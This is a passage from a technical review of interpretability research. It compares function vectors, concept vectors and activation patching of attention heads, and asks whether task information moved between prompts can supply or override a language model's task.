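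Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads and changed during training, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

### Instructions, examples and new wordings

A prompt can also state the task directly, for example by asking the model to map a country to its capital. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built function vectors from instructions like this. In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts without examples.

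The heads identified using instructions were mostly different from those identified using examples. The two top-20 lists shared only 4 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 7 in Llama 3.2 3B. Two random lists of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average, so the overlap is well above chance.

Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from the size of the addition.

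Smaller changes in wording seem to matter less. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested 12 tasks, each with eight wordings, in six models. Each vector was the average of the whole residual stream on prompts with examples minus its average on prompts without them. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on past tenses was 89% when the vector came from the same wording and 79% when it came from another. For plurals, accuracy was 85% with the same wording and 89% with another. The largest drop was on translation into Spanish, from 83% to 66%.

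These results are good evidence that task information carries over between wordings. They are weaker evidence about individual heads, because the residual stream also contains MLP outputs. The target prompts also named the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vectors only had to strengthen a request already in the prompt.

### Causal heads and format-invariant heads

A change of format has larger effects. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) presented seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, as English word pairs, as word pairs in another language, and as multiple-choice questions. It ranked the heads of four models in two ways. The first ranking used the patching method of Todd and colleagues to measure how far each head's output restores the answer. The second was based on whether a head writes similar vectors for the same relation in different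 formats. This was measured by calculating the cosine similarity of each head's outputs on every pair of prompts, then correlating it with whether the two prompts used the same relation.

The two rankings picked out different heads, and in Llama 3.1 70B no head was in the top 20 of both. Opiełka and colleagues call the summed output of the top format-invariant heads a concept vector. Two function vectors for the same relation were almost at right angles when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions.

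To see what this does to the answer, they mixed three antonym pairs with two English–French translations in one prompt and asked for the next word. Llama 3.1 70B tends to continue with the translation. For the query "salty", they added antonym vectors from each format and recorded which token's probability rose most:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English pairs | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49 points) |
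| French pairs | start of a French word (+31 points) | "sweet" (+54 points) |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket (+53 points) | "sweet" (+35 points) |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions carries the format of the prompts as well as the task. It promotes a bracket because those prompts put the answer letter in brackets.

This is only one query. Concept vectors generally had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and almost no effect in prompts without examples. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can introduce a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains.

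They also patched single heads from one format to another. The largest effect on the correct answer's probability was 0.41 from French pairs to English pairs and 0.23 from multiple choice to English pairs, but only 0.02 from English pairs to multiple choice. Whether a head's output transfers can therefore depend on which format it is patched from and which it is patched into.

### How strong the push has to be

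A vector that changes the answer may still be unlike anything the model normally produces. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured the natural change in the residual stream between prompts with shuffled and correct examples. The function vectors that worked were 77 times as large as that change for past tenses in a Qwen model, and 26 times as large for translation into Spanish in a Llama model.

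For comparison, they replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from the correct prompt, at one layer and every layer after it. The function vectors produced 54% of this effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. When the vectors were the size of the natural change, they produced less than 2%. Replacing the stream at only the first of those layers also had almost no effect.

Shih and colleagues chose multipliers of 15 and 10 because they worked well, which presumably explains much of the difference in size. The single-layer replacement may also have failed because later heads kept reading from the shuffled examples. The results still show that a successful function vector needn't recreate the state the model reaches by itself.

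They also describe an edit that the model does use as its own state. They trained a Qwen model to write down the state of a small system after every move, then changed one bit in the model's internal representation of a written state without changing the visible text. For two versions of the system, the model's next step followed the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the edit wasn't just promoting a fixed answer. But this state was in the residual stream of a specially trained model, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary heads write states that can be moved to another prompt.

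### Four tests of a head's role

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asks how much the usual evidence about a head implies about transfer. The study covers Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all trained to follow instructions. It uses five families of questions, about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. Quirke separates four tests:

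1. **Necessity.** Zero a head at every token and measure how far the correct answer's log-probability falls. The fall should be larger than on other families of questions.
2. **Decodability.** Check whether a simple classifier can tell from the head's output which kind of question the prompt asks.
3. **Same-prompt repair.** Zero the head, then restore its original output only at the tokens of the prompt or only at those of the answer. The score is the share of the damage that this repairs.
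4. **Cross-prompt transfer.** Take the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation and insert it into a matching prompt that asks for another. The answer should switch to the one that the first operation gives.

Quirke tested 18 combinations of model and question family, including a control family of factual questions, and found a set of five heads with a clearly selective effect in 13 of them. The classifiers identified the family from the outputs of five selected heads with 76–93% accuracy. But random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well, so passing the second test is weak evidence about any particular head.

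#### Adding and subtracting hours

Questions about times, such as what time it is some hours before or after a given time, looked promising in Qwen. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on any other family of questions. Restoring the output of the leading head, 0.0, repaired 82% of the damage at prompt positions but only 6% at answer positions, so the head affects the answer mainly while the model reads the question.

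Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, which makes that answer about 3.4 times as probable. The rise was larger, at 1.338, when both prompts asked for the same operation, so an instruction to switch from subtraction to addition can't explain the effect. Other candidate answers also became more probable, including impossible ones, so the insertion seems to have moved general information about the source prompt.

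The controls exclude different explanations:

| Control | What it inserts | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | output from a differently presented prompt that asks for the same operation | an effect of the new context alone |
| Same answer | output from a prompt with a different operation but the same answer | an effect of the answer itself |
| Same prompt | the target prompt's own output | damage from the patching procedure |
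| Matched random | a random change of the same size | an effect of size alone |

Head 0.0 may be a weaker candidate than the first three tests suggest. It is in the first layer, where the residual stream contains only the token embeddings. It can pass on a word such as "after", but no earlier layer has combined that word with the rest of the question.

#### The other heads

Other heads with strong repair scores did no better:

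| Model and questions | Head | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in the source answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digit properties | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |

In the last row, a control that kept the same comparison changed the scores by a similar amount. None of the heads Quirke tested passed all four tests.

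Some of these failures are less surprising than they would seem from the repair scores, because a score of 1.00 means that restoring the head repairs all the damage, however small. Zeroing Llama's head 0.5 lowers the correct answer's log-probability by only 0.118 nats, which reduces its probability by about 11%. Moving the output of a head with so small an effect could hardly reverse an answer, even if the output did specify the operation.

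Quirke also tried a direction in Qwen's residual stream that separates addition from subtraction in expressions such as (a + b) × c. Adding this direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts to switch addition to subtraction and 32 attempts to do the reverse. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 11% for each switch, which rules out a large effect of that direction at that layer. The result was the same for (a + b) + c.

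#### What the failures leave open

The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question family. The prompts used fixed templates, with 25 questions per family, and the head-transfer results have no confidence intervals. Quirke moved the outputs of at most five heads at a time, so the test could have missed a state spread over more heads or stored in MLP blocks.

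The positive controls also don't match the main test. In Qwen, a function vector raised success on comparison questions from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, so the method can detect a state that supplies a task. But when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at 0%.

The other positive control was a two-layer model that Quirke trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact state for the operation. Changing that state made the model switch to the other operation 94% of the time, up from 4%, compared with 33% for the strongest control. This shows that the method can detect an override in principle, but the state was in the residual stream of a tiny model. No control shows that the method would detect an override carried by the attention heads of a large model, so the failed transfers do not prove that no portable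 state exists.

### Supplying a task and overriding one

The function-vector results and Quirke's failures are compatible because they mostly come from different kinds of test. A prompt without examples leaves the task open, so a function vector only has to supply the task. A subtraction prompt already states its task, so an addition signal moved into it has to override that task. The remaining heads and MLP blocks still process the original request, and their combined effect may be stronger than the inserted output. Quirke's test of the same function vector in both kinds of prompt is direct evidence for this distinction, although it comes from one model and one family of questions.

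Transfer results also depend on how the heads were chosen. Todd and colleagues chose heads because inserting their outputs restored the right answer, whereas Quirke chose heads because removing them hurt the model's performance. Heads chosen by the first method are much more likely to pass a transfer test.

Some interventions do override a stated task, so the distinction isn't absolute. When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to a sentence that ended by asking for a word's synonym, GPT-J gave an antonym 52.7% of the time, up from 2.4%. The test was fairly lenient because they kept adding the vector as the model generated text and counted an antonym anywhere in the next five tokens.

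The strongest counterexample is in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, which moved queries instead of outputs. In one prompt, Llama 70B had to find the fruit in a list, and in another, the vehicle in a different list. When the researchers inserted the queries of 79 heads from the first prompt into the second, the model preferred the fruit in the second list 86.3% of the time. The same swap worked 0.2% of the time with function-vector heads and never with random heads.

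The two lists had no items in common, so the queries can't have worked by carrying over the first answer. The queries worked 80% of the time even when the first list contained no fruit. Removing these heads cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while removing random heads left it at 99.6%. The heads are therefore necessary for the task and can override a request. The researchers had searched for a set of heads with this effect, and they moved far more heads at once than Quirke did.

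Even this transfer almost never worked when the question came before the list, apparently because the model had already marked the matching item, as in multiple-choice questions. It did work when the question came after the list.
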